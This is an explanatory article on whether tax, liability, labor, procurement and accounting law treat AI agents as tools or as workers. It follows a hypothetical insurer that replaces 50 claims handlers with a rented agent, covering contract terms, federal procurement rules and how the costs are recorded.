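# Treating AI Systems as Tools or as Workers in Tax, Liability, Labor, Procurement and Accounting Law

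## Tools, workers and AI agents in law

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions toward a goal, such as sending messages, buying things or changing records, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Businesses have begun to give these systems work that employees used to do. Tax, liability, labor, procurement and accounting law all developed around a division between the equipment and services a business buys and the people it employs. AI agents are hard to classify under this division because a business buys them like equipment but assigns them work as it would an employee.

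### What an AI agent does

Ordinary business software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An insurance company's claims program might store a claim, check that the customer has paid the premium and put the file in a clerk's queue. The clerk then decides what to do next. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also draft the letter to the customer, but a person has to ask for the draft and send it. With an AI agent, the user supplies the goal and the system works out the steps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots" and AI agents "autopilots". The agent carries out its plan through other programs, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a web browser, while a person checks on it only occasionally.

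The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a similar definition. Its expert group describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as circumstances change. The group uses "agentic AI" only for several agents that divide a larger task, according to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of its report.

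The German insurer Allianz uses seven AI agents in Australia to process online claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. One agent plans the workflow and another handles data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, compare the claim with weather records, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. The last agent writes a summary for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that claims below 500 Australian dollars, which used to take four days or more to process, now reach human review within five minutes of filing.

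The important change for lawyers is that AI agents can take actions, such as issuing a refund, logging in to somebody else's website or committing their user to a purchase. Disputes over chatbots have mostly concerned the system's inputs and outputs. Agents also raise questions under older laws on agency, contract, tort (civil wrongs) and computer access, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. Few of those laws mention AI agents.

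### The two treatments

Western legal systems distinguish between persons, who hold rights and bear duties, and things, which people have rights over. Property and product law govern things. Ning and Ding (2026) argue in *Beyond Tools and Persons* that autonomous AI systems don't fit comfortably in either category.

A company's rights and obligations depend heavily on whether the law treats something as a tool or a worker. A company that owns a machine maintains it, spreads its cost over its years of use, and scraps it when a better one comes along, without notice or severance pay. If the machine is defective, the company may have a claim against the maker. A company that employs a person has different obligations. The Department of Labor's *Myths and Facts*, a guide to employee status in the United States, lists the main ones besides wages: the minimum wage and overtime pay, job-protected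 family and medical leave, protection against discrimination and retaliation, workers' compensation for injuries on the job, unemployment insurance, and the employer's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes.

Employees owe duties in return, including a duty of loyalty that a machine could not breach. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the judge-made US law on people who act for others. Under its rules, employees and other agents must act loyally for the person they represent, stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions.

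The reasons for these differences do not all apply to AI agents in the same way. Minimum wages and medical leave exist because workers need money and fall ill, and current law does not treat an AI agent as someone such rules could protect. But rules about wrongdoing on the job largely protect outsiders, and a customer loses the same amount of money from a mistake whether a clerk or a program made it.

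*Tool treatment* means a legal rule that treats an AI system as equipment, software or a purchased service. *Worker treatment* means a legal rule that treats an AI system, for some purpose, as if it were an employee or other person acting for someone. No AI system is a legal person today, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. But lawmakers could apply a rule about workers to an AI agent without making it a legal person. For example, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors that would place legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily granting them personhood.

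### A confusion over the word "agent"

In computer science an agent is, roughly, anything that acts, but in law the word describes a relationship between persons. The American Law Institute defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the *principal*, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An employee is an agent whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how the employee does the work. Lord Herschell complained in an English case of 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'", and the software industry's use of the word has added to the confusion.

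An AI agent is not an agent under agency law. The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, explained the reasoning in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, at about the time the Restatement came out. She wrote that a program cannot be a principal or an agent because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations, so agency law groups it with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine. That holds even when the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

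The commentary qualifies its statement that computer programs are instruments with the words "at present." Scholars have argued for decades over those words and the idea behind them, and Kolt collects the main positions. John Fischer proposed in 1997 that where a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Anthony Bellia objected that the result would no longer be recognizable as a relationship between principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggested a sliding scale, with the case for agency law growing stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects to the sliding scale because a principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's authority. Agency law would therefore be least useful for the systems that act most independently, where the hard cases will arise. On this view, treating AI systems as workers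 could leave an injured customer worse off than treating them as tools would.

### One agent, several answers

A single decision by a court or legislature on whether AI agents are tools or workers would depart from how the law classifies human workers. The Department of Labor explains that the same person can be an employee under one federal statute and an independent contractor under another. Each statute has its own purpose and so its own test. The minimum-wage test is whether the worker depends economically on the employer, while the federal tax test is mainly whether the employer has the right to control how the worker does the job. Under the minimum-wage statute, the label the parties put on the relationship is irrelevant. By the same logic, a company that lists AI agents on its organization chart, as some do, has not made them employees.

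A thing's legal status can also vary between areas of law. DeMott gives the example of a ship. Maritime law makes the ship itself liable in some circumstances, almost as though it were a person, but agency law treats it as an instrument that cannot appoint anyone or instruct a lawyer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) generalizes the idea, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant in part, for a given purpose.

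Electronic contracts already blur the line between tools and workers. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its force merely because an "electronic agent" made it without human review, so long as the law attributes the program's action to the person it is supposed to bind. A business can therefore be bound much as if a clerk had signed, an outcome that resembles worker treatment. But the reasoning is tool treatment, since the official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a parallel model law for the states, calls such a program a tool of its user.

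So each rule has to be checked separately to see whether it treats AI agents as tools or as workers. US law today mostly treats them as tools, but it does so under separate rules, and changing one need not affect the others. If a court held companies responsible for their AI agents' mistakes just as it holds them responsible for their employees' mistakes, the fee for the software would not become a wage, and the company would owe no payroll tax on it.

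### Who answers for harm

Four terms from liability law recur at almost every step. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer, or an AI agent doing the same job, sends a customer's medical file to a stranger.

*Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. Its main form is respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), under which an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of the job. Nolo's *Respondeat Superior Definition* stresses that the employer need not have done anything wrong itself. If a human handler carelessly sent the file, the insurer must pay even if it hired and trained the handler well. The insurer is not vicariously liable if the handler was on a "frolic", the legal term for an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's.

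*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, and a person whose negligence causes harm is liable for that harm. If the AI agent sent the file, the customer could argue that the insurer was itself negligent, for example by giving the software access to medical records without testing what it would do with them.

*Strict liability* is liability that does not require proof of carelessness. The textbook example is a company that blasts rock with explosives, which must pay for the damage it causes even if it was careful.

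*Product liability* is the liability of makers and sellers for harm that a defective product causes, and part of it is strict. The customer would bring such a claim against the *developer*, the company that built the AI model or the agent, not the *deployer*, the organization that uses the agent in its own business.

Treating an AI program as a tool can help or hurt a customer who sues its deployer. DeMott expressly says that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee on a frolic, so the deployer cannot use that defense. But if the program is only an instrument, the deployer has no employee whose wrong it could answer for, and the customer has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

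### An insurer as the running example

This section follows the rules step by step through the example of a hypothetical insurer with 120 full-time staff at one site in the United States. Sixty of them are claims handlers who each earn $60,000 a year. The insurer plans to cut 50 of these jobs and give the work to an AI agent, which it will rent from a developer for $1.2 million a year after a one-time set-up cost of $600,000. The ten remaining handlers will approve the agent's output.

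The plan would save $3.0 million a year in wages (50 × $60,000). If benefits such as health insurance cost 20% of wages, it would save another $600,000 a year. Both figures exclude taxes.

The pay in the example is on the low side. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, the median US claims handler earned $78,000 in May 2025, though the median at health insurers was $59,800, very close to the example. Real insurers are moving in the same direction as the one in the example. Travelers, a large US insurer, uses an AI assistant to take customers' calls about car damage, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of Allianz, plans to cut between 1,500 and 1,800 jobs across Europe and gives AI as a reason,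 according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026).

The invented insurer makes an unusually large cut, removing five in six handlers at a single site. Allianz Partners employs more than 22,000 people, so its reduction comes to about 8% at most, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US jobs in claims work to fall by only 6% between 2025 and 2035. A deep cut is useful in an example because it triggers rules that a slower change might never trigger.

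The insurer meets its legal questions in roughly this order:

| Step | What the insurer has to find out | Main source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Is it buying software, a service or labor, and on what terms? | Contract and procurement law |
| Record | Does the set-up cost count in full this year, or over several years? | Accounting standards |
| Tax | Which taxes fall on the agent's fee, and which on a handler's wages? | Income, sales and payroll tax law |
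| Staff | What does it owe the 50 handlers, and whom must it tell beforehand? | Labor and employment law |
| Answer for harm | When the agent injures someone, does the insurer pay, or the developer? | Tort, product liability, contract and criminal law |
| Supervise | Who checks the agent's work, and who answers for the checking? | Liability law, regulation and company policy |

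## Buying an AI agent

The insurer can license the agent as software, subscribe to it, or pay the developer to run it and hand over finished claims. The agent might behave identically under all three contracts, but the contracts would differ on who controls the work, who promises that it is correct, and who pays for errors. A government agency has less choice because procurement rules attach separate duties to software and to services.

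### From license to outsourced service

Businesses used to run most software on their own computers under a license. Vendors then moved to software as a service (SaaS), in which the customer subscribes to a program that runs on the vendor's computers. In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Vorys places both models on a spectrum that ends in services, and sees contracts for AI agents moving toward that end.

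| Form | Who controls the work | What the vendor usually promises | Who usually bears the cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | The deployer, which runs the software itself | The software works as documented | The deployer |
| Subscription | The deployer assigns the tasks, but the vendor maintains and changes the model | The system is available | The deployer, apart from small refunds |
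| Outsourced service | The vendor, within agreed procedures | Accurate work, delivered on time | The vendor, up to a cap |

Most AI contracts so far have been subscriptions. The vendor maintains the model and caps its liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Morgan Lewis's *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) explains that this arrangement made sense while a person made all the important decisions. Large buyers of agents now ask for terms used in business process outsourcing, in which a company hands a whole function, such as payroll, to an outside firm. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) lists warranties, targets for results, wider indemnities and audit rights among these terms.

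The written terms matter because the default rules give a buyer little protection. Under US law, a seller of goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, while a service provider generally promises only reasonable care. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a hosted agent fits that category less easily. Even where the implied promise would apply, vendors routinely disclaim it.

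Any of these forms can include payment per completed task. According to PYMNTS's *The Services Budget Is AI's Biggest Prize*, vendors now charge by transactions processed, workflows automated or a share of the savings. HFS Research, an analyst firm, asked 40 providers of generative AI services about their pricing. On average, 30% of their 2024 engagements had some outcome-based, consumption-based or risk-sharing element, and the providers expected more than 50% by 2026. These figures overstate how much risk vendors have accepted, because a consumption charge rises with use regardless of the quality of the work.

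When a vendor charges per completed task, the buyer's bill depends on what counts as completed. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charged $0.99 per "resolution" in 2025. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help.

A third company, the integrator, often installs the agent and connects it to the deployer's systems. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers deals in which the deployer has one contract with the agent's provider and another with the integrator. If the insurer spends its $600,000 set-up budget this way, the developer can blame a bad payment on the integrator's configuration, and the integrator can blame it on the model. The insurer needs each contract to specify who investigates and who pays during the investigation.

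### The terms that decide who pays

The scope of authority is the list of things the agent may do. The insurer might let the agent make payments of up to $5,000 but require a human decision for any denial. If the developer has promised that the agent will stay within a written limit, the insurer can claim breach of contract when the agent exceeds it. The limit does not bind policyholders, whose rights against the insurer depend on other law.

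Service levels are measurable targets, and the vendor usually gives a partial refund if it misses one. The traditional target is uptime. A vendor that promises 99.9% uptime can be offline for almost nine hours a year, and it can meet that target even if the agent regularly pays the wrong people. PYMNTS reports that contracts for agents increasingly set targets for accuracy and financial error rates instead.

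A liability cap limits the vendor's total payout, often to the previous twelve months' fees. Such a cap favors a vendor of agents. The insurer's agent costs $24,000 a year for each job it replaces, compared with $72,000 in wages and benefits, so a cap tied to fees is small relative to the value of the work. If competition halves the fee, the cap halves too, but a wrongly paid claim still costs the insurer as much as before.

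An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified events, typically a claim by an outsider. Software vendors commonly indemnify customers against claims that the software infringes a patent or copyright. That indemnity would not cover a policyholder's claim that the agent sent their medical file to a stranger, so the insurer would need a broader one to pass that loss on to the vendor.

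These promises are all hard to enforce without evidence. The insurer needs logs of what information the agent had, which programs it used, which version of the model was running and who approved the result. It also needs the right to inspect those logs, including after the contract ends.

The version matters because a vendor can replace the model during a contract. A human claims handler who worked well in March will probably work well in April, but a new model may fail on claims that the old one got right. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers ask for access to the successor model to run their own tests, because a buyer who knows only that the current model will be withdrawn doesn't know whether the next one works.

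### Vendors of digital workers

Some vendors market their agents as staff. A senior executive at a service provider told HFS Research: "We're no longer contracting for people. We're contracting for digital labor." Alpha7X's *Why Agentic AI Breaks Old Contracts And What Comes Next*, a marketing piece by one such vendor, rejects both software and staffing language. Alpha7X describes service levels based on accuracy, turnaround time and exception handling, and says the client owns its data and outputs while Alpha7X owns the platform and models. It gives less detail there about what it pays when it misses a target.

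Vendors often promise less in their standard terms than in their marketing. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 as "digital labor" at $2 per conversation, but its standard services agreement capped Salesforce's liability at the fees the customer had paid in the preceding twelve months, the same cap it applied to ordinary software. Faegre Drinker's *Moving From Generative AI to AI Agents* notes that most generative AI vendors disclaim all liability for the accuracy of the output, but an agent's output is the completed job the customer paid for.

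The insurer could easily sign a contract that prices the agent like labor but provides the remedies of a software contract. Suppose the agent takes over 24,000 claims a year, 480 for each of the 50 jobs. The developer offers to charge $50 per completed claim, which comes to the same $1.2 million a year, and points out that a human handler costs $150 per claim. In the contract, the developer promises 99.9% uptime, disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, makes the insurer responsible for reviewing them, and caps liability at twelve months' fees.

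The agent then misreads an exclusion in the policy and, for six months, overpays one claim in six by an average of $900. The overpayments total $1.8 million across 2,000 claims. The system never went offline, so the insurer gets no refund for downtime. The developer never promised accuracy, so there is probably no breach, in which case the $1.2 million cap is irrelevant. The developer can also point out that the insurer's ten remaining handlers approved every payment. The developer has also charged $100,000 for the 2,000 mistaken claims, because each counts as completed.

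If the insurer's own employees had made the mistake, it would probably have absorbed the loss, since US employers seldom recover the cost of ordinary carelessness from staff. But it would have trained those employees and could have corrected them directly. If it had hired an outsourcing firm, the firm would have controlled the work and, under typical terms, paid for at least part of the error. With the AI agent, the insurer in this example has neither an employer's control nor an outsourcing customer's remedies.

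### Federal procurement rules

A federal agency that wants to buy an agent to process benefit claims must also follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing. The government is rewriting the FAR. In 2025 the council that maintains it issued replacement text, which nearly all agencies adopted as "deviations", meaning authorized departures from the codified regulation. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, told its buyers to follow the replacement Part 7 instead of the codified one.

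Formal rulemaking for the FAR overhaul began in June 2026 with four of twelve planned proposed rules, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, also from Wiley Rein, covers sixteen more parts, including those on commercial buying and contract types. Section numbers therefore depend on the version of the FAR. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 37 Crosswalk* matches the old numbers to the new ones for service contracts.

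| Subject | Codified FAR | Replacement text | Proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a service contract | 37.101 | 37.001 | Reworded |
| Personal services | 37.104 | Subpart 37.2 | Few changes |
| Inherently governmental functions | Subpart 7.5 | Subpart 7.5 | Moves to Part 37 |
| Standard contract clauses | Numbers begin 52.2 | Numbers begin 52.2 | May begin 52.4 |

**Software or service.** The agency first has to decide whether it is buying software or a service. Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul* directs it to buy commercial products or commercial services whenever feasible, and an off-the-shelf agent could be either. Part 37 defines a service contract as one that "directly engages the time and effort of a contractor" to perform a task. A subscription to an agent that the agency runs itself hardly fits that definition, because the contractor's staff may spend no time on the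 agency's claims. Under the proposed definition, the test is whether the contract's primary purpose is "obtaining services". That might cover such a subscription, but the definition does not say what counts as a service.

Whether an agency buys an AI agent as a service or as commercial software affects quality as well as paperwork. A service contract must, as far as practicable, be performance-based, describing the outcome and setting measurable standards. The agency must also prefer a firm fixed price. Commercial software is normally sold under the vendor's license terms, which have the weaknesses that hurt the insurer above.

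The replacement text also drops the rules for comparing the cost of federal employees with that of a contractor, because Congress has blocked competitions between the two since 2008. One of the deleted clauses gave displaced federal employees the first claim on jobs under the new contract. That clause would have done little for employees replaced by an AI agent, since the contractor might have no jobs to offer.

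An agency may not pay a contractor to perform "inherently governmental functions," meaning work that only the government should do. Part 7 lists functions such as deciding cases, setting policy, awarding contracts and selecting federal employees. Contractors can often do the supporting work, but Part 37 requires special oversight of recommendations and analyses that could influence a government decision.

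These limits apply to "all contracts for services", which leaves a gap for AI agents. If a contractor uses an agent to decide who gets a benefit, the contract is unlawful. If the agency licenses the agent and runs it itself, the subpart arguably does not apply, even though the same model makes the same decisions. Lawyers could argue that the agency's officials still decide and only use the agent as a tool. That argument is convincing when an official studies each case, but much weaker when the official approves hundreds a day. Moving the rules into Part 37, which covers service contracts, would make them depend even more on how the agency buys the agent.

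The same gap exists in bid evaluation. Part 37 generally bars agencies from hiring outside advisers to evaluate proposals for a new contract unless the agency's head finds that qualified government staff are not readily available. But there was still no federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI in these evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

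**Personal services.** Agencies also need specific authority from Congress to supervise a contractor's employees as if they were civil servants. The rule stops agencies from bypassing competitive federal hiring laws. Relatively continuous supervision of a contractor's staff is a warning sign under Part 37, but an official can give an AI agent instructions all day without triggering the rule, because the agent is not a contractor's employee. The vendor's engineers are contractor employees, so the rule still applies to them if they work in the agency's office and adjust the agent on an official's orders.

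**Wages.** The Service Contract Labor Standards, a federal statute, require contractors on most service contracts above $2,500 to pay their service employees at least the wages and benefits that the Department of Labor sets for the locality. An agent earns no wage, so a bidder that uses agents can undercut one that pays people the required rate. The wage floor is meant to stop contractors from competing by cutting pay, but it doesn't prevent this. It still protects the employees who remain on the contract.

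**Labor-hour billing.** Under a labor-hour contract, the government pays a fixed rate for each hour that qualified people work. Suppose a contractor charges $100 an hour for an analyst who needs 40 hours to write a report. If an AI agent drafts the report in minutes and the analyst spends five hours checking it, the proper bill falls from $4,000 to $500. Knowingly billing the other 35 hours as the analyst's work could bring triple damages under the False Claims Act. The contractor can try to recover the agent's cost elsewhere in the price, such as in overhead. A fixed price of $4,000 avoids the billing problem, but the contractor keeps the entire saving unless the agency negotiates a lower price.

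### The White House memoranda and the GSA clause

Two White House memoranda of April 2025 partly fill these gaps. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI, and its strictest requirements apply where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people. For those uses, agencies had a year to introduce testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and an appeal process for affected people, or stop using the system. The duties depend on how an agency uses the system, so it cannot avoid them by licensing software instead of buying a service. But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies and gives a rejected applicant no right to sue.

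Memorandum M-25-22, which covers buying AI, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, secure their rights to data and keep vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. It favors AI developed and produced in the United States. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, drew on the memorandum for its first draft of an AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

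The March draft of GSA's proposed AI contract clause would have overridden commercial license terms that the government had already accepted, as Crowell & Moring noted in *AI for Government* (2026). Contractors objected strongly. A revised draft in June gave them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor that resells another company's model has little control over how the model behaves, and the agency that buys it has even less.

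GSA issued the final language of its AI contract clause in the fall as a deviation from its own regulations, effective October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause expressly covers agentic systems and prevails over a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. They must also report any material change that significantly weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance within seven days, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time.

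The clause treats accuracy more like a software contract than an outsourcing contract, because it requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. The clause generally exempts AI that a contractor uses internally, so it usually would not cover the analyst's report in the billing example.

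The European Union has voluntary model clauses for public buyers, which a procurement group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for others. The supplier promises risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy, and the buyer can audit compliance. These terms cover the quality of the system more fully than GSA's clause does, but payment and liability are deliberately left to the main contract, so a public buyer that adopted every clause could still have the insurer's $1.8 million problem.

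### What the insurer should buy

A plain subscription would suit the insurer if the agent only drafted letters. For an agent that processes 24,000 claims a year, it should ask the developer for service terms, even if it keeps the subscription price. It should ask for:

- a limit on payments that the developer enforces in the software;
- an accuracy target that the insurer measures on its own sample of claims;
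- no fee for a claim that the insurer has to reopen within 90 days because of the agent's error;
- compensation for overpayments, under a separate and higher cap;
- an indemnity for policyholders' claims that result from the agent's errors;
- complete logs, and time to test each new model before it handles live claims.

The developer will charge for this protection, say an extra $300,000 a year to cover errors like the one above in full. On that risk alone, the insurer breaks even if the chance of a $1.8 million loss is one in six each year. It can estimate that chance by running the agent on old claims before it signs. If the developer won't sell the protection at any reasonable price, it may not trust its own product. Accountants apply their own test to decide how the insurer records the cost, even if the contract is called a service.

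The insurer should also find out whether the developer could pay. A $3 million cap is worth little from a start-up with $1 million in the bank. When federal agencies contract for outside doctors, Part 37 requires them to see proof of an active malpractice policy before the doctors start work. The insurer could ask the developer for equivalent proof of insurance.

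## Recording an AI agent in the accounts

The insurer's accountants must decide whether each payment for the agent buys an asset. If a payment gives the insurer control of something that will be useful in later years, the insurer *capitalizes* the cost, recording an asset and spreading the cost over those years. If not, it *expenses* the cost, counting all of it against profit in the year it arises. Tax deductions follow different rules.

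US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes. Listed companies in the EU, and companies in most other countries, follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. Neither board has a standard for AI. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) explains that US accountants have to apply rules on software, research and services that mostly predate generative AI.

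### Why a trained workforce is not an asset

Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, a company controls a resource if it can obtain the resource's future benefits and keep others from using them. A claims handler can resign and take her skills to a competitor, so under the standard a company usually has too little control over a skilled team, or over the benefits of training it, to record either as an asset. US rules lead to the same result for ordinary staff. The insurer therefore expenses its handlers' training, and their wages as they earn them.

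The workforce stays off the balance sheet even when a buyer pays for it. Suppose a larger company buys the insurer and pays an extra $2 million because the 60 handlers are experienced. Under both US and international rules, the buyer cannot list an "assembled workforce" as a separate asset, because the buyer cannot sell it apart from the business. The $2 million becomes part of goodwill, the part of the price that the buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. If the buyer then dismisses 50 of the handlers, the goodwill stays on the books unless the business as a whole has lost value.

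Wages can become part of an asset when employees build something the company controls. Under US rules, a company capitalizes engineers' pay for the time they spend directly on an eligible software project. The insurer might therefore capitalize $60,000 of an engineer's pay for connecting the agent to its claims database and spread the expense over several years, but it would have to immediately expense $60,000 spent teaching handlers to read policy exclusions. Both would improve claims handling for years, but the training would reduce this year's profit by more.

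### The test for a software license

Under US GAAP, a contract for hosted software includes a software license only if the customer has the right to take possession of the software at any time during the contract without a significant penalty, and can feasibly run it on its own hardware or have a company unrelated to the vendor host it. Crowe finds that most business AI platforms fail this test, because the vendor keeps the model and few customers could run it themselves. The insurer would then treat its $1.2 million fee as payment for a service and expense it each year.

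If the contract did include a license, the insurer would record an asset and a debt for the fees it had not yet paid. A three-year license at $1.2 million a year would add somewhat less than $3.6 million to each side of the balance sheet, because the later payments are worth less today. Annual profit would hardly change. But the cost would appear mostly as amortization, the yearly charge for using up an intangible asset, and many companies publicize a profit figure called EBITDA that excludes amortization. The insurer's EBITDA would be about $1.2 million a year higher than it would be without a license, even though the same agent would be doing the same work.

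IASB's *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026), a staff paper, reports that a few companies and accounting firms had seen contracts for hosted software structured to help demonstrate control. A few businesses that both buy and sell hosted software complained to the staff that they could not record an asset for what they bought, yet insisted that their own customers controlled nothing.

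The insurer could get control by downloading an open-weight model, a trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to run. Crowe points out that most such models are free, so there is no purchase cost to capitalize. The insurer would expense its early experiments as research. Once it had settled on a method and management had committed the money, it could capitalize the engineers' time and the computing costs of adapting the model. It would expense later retraining to restore lost accuracy, but retraining the model for a new kind of claim could start a new project with its own asset.

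### Set-up costs

A company can spread the set-up costs of a hosted service over time, even though it expenses the subscription. US GAAP applies the same tests to these costs as to a company's own software projects. The insurer can usually capitalize the cost of connecting the agent to its systems, configuring it and testing it. It must expense the cost of comparing vendors, training staff and most work on converting old data. The capitalized amount goes on the balance sheet with prepaid fees, and each year's share goes in the same income-statement line as the subscription, as Accounting Today's *EITF reaches consensus on accounting for cloud computing implementation costs* reported when the rule was agreed.

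The insurer spreads this cost over the contract term, counting renewals only if they are reasonably certain. If it signs for three years, it can spread the $600,000 over three years. A one-year contract would make it easier to leave a bad developer, but the insurer might have to expense the whole $600,000 in the first year.

FASB's *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* (2025) changes when a company starts capitalizing software costs. The old rules divide a software project into three stages and allow a company to capitalize only in the middle one, which suits teams that plan everything before they build. The update removes the stages. A company will start capitalizing when management has authorized and committed to funding the project and the software will probably be completed and used as intended. A project does not meet this last condition while there is "significant development uncertainty,"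 meaning that the software has novel or unproven features and testing has not yet resolved the uncertainty about them, or that the company is still substantially changing what it wants the software to do.

Two of FASB's examples show how much this can matter. In one, a company hires an established vendor to install a business system and only has to choose among existing features, so it starts capitalizing on the day it signs. In the other, a company develops software with a novel function. It needs 25 months to prove the function works and one more to finish testing, and it capitalizes only that last month's costs. An insurer that installs a proven claims agent resembles the first company, while one that is still finding out whether its agent can read policy exclusions is closer to the second.

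Companies must apply the change in fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027 (2028 for companies that use the calendar year), but may adopt it early. FASB expects little change for most software, but it expects that companies developing software to sell as a hosted service may capitalize less. The new rule may therefore affect the agent's developer more than the insurer.

International rules are stricter about set-up costs. According to the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement* (2021), the customer often has no asset, because it controls neither the vendor's software nor the changes made to it. The timing of the expense then depends partly on who does the work. If an outside integrator sets up the agent, the customer expenses the cost as the work is done. If the developer does the work and it is not distinct from access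 to the agent, the customer expenses the cost over the contract. A customer can still record an asset if it gets extra code that it controls. Companies told the IASB's staff that these rules had caused large one-time expenses for projects they expected to benefit from for years.

### The effect on the insurer's profit

The 50 handlers cost $3.6 million a year in wages and benefits. The table compares that with the agent's cost, assuming a three-year contract that starts on the first day of the insurer's fiscal year. All figures are in millions of dollars and exclude taxes and severance pay.

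| Cost counted against profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 handlers | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 10.80 |
| Agent, all set-up costs spread | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| Agent, $150,000 of set-up is staff training | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 4.20 |
| Agent, all set-up costs expensed at once | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.20 |

If the insurer can spread all the set-up costs, profit before tax rises by $2.2 million a year. If it has to expense them at once, profit rises by $1.8 million in the first year and $2.4 million in each of the next two. The total gain is $6.6 million either way, so the accounting treatment should not decide whether the insurer buys the agent, though it could influence a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit.

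Spreading the set-up cost also leaves $400,000 on the balance sheet after one year, which the insurer must generally expense if it abandons the agent then. A mistake by the agent can cost far more. The $1.8 million of overpayments in the earlier example would cut the first-year gain from $2.2 million to $400,000, unless the insurer recovered some of the money. The overpayments would appear in the accounts as higher claims costs, with nothing to connect them to the agent.

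### What readers of the accounts can no longer see

Expensed AI costs go in the income-statement line for the function they serve, according to Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*. The agent's fee therefore belongs in the same line as the handlers' wages. That line fell from $4.32 million with 60 handlers to $2.12 million with ten handlers and the agent. An investor would see that claims handling had become cheaper but could not tell whether the insurer had automated the work, sent it abroad or simply received fewer claims.

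A new US rule will help with part of this. *FASB's New ASU* (2024), from TheCorporateCounsel.net, describes Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, which requires public companies to disclose how much employee compensation, inventory purchases, depreciation and amortization each relevant expense line includes. The breakdown goes in the notes and leaves the income statement unchanged. According to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*, the rule applies to annual reports for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later.

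If the insurer were a public company, its notes would show employee compensation in claims handling falling from $4.32 million to $720,000. The agent's $1.4 million would be included in the remaining expenses, along with items such as outsourcing fees and postage. The company has to describe these expenses in words but does not have to give an amount for each. Under the rule, investors will therefore see that a company is spending less on employees, but not what replaced them. If the insurer had licensed the agent and run it itself, the cost would appear under depreciation or amortization, combined with that of other software.

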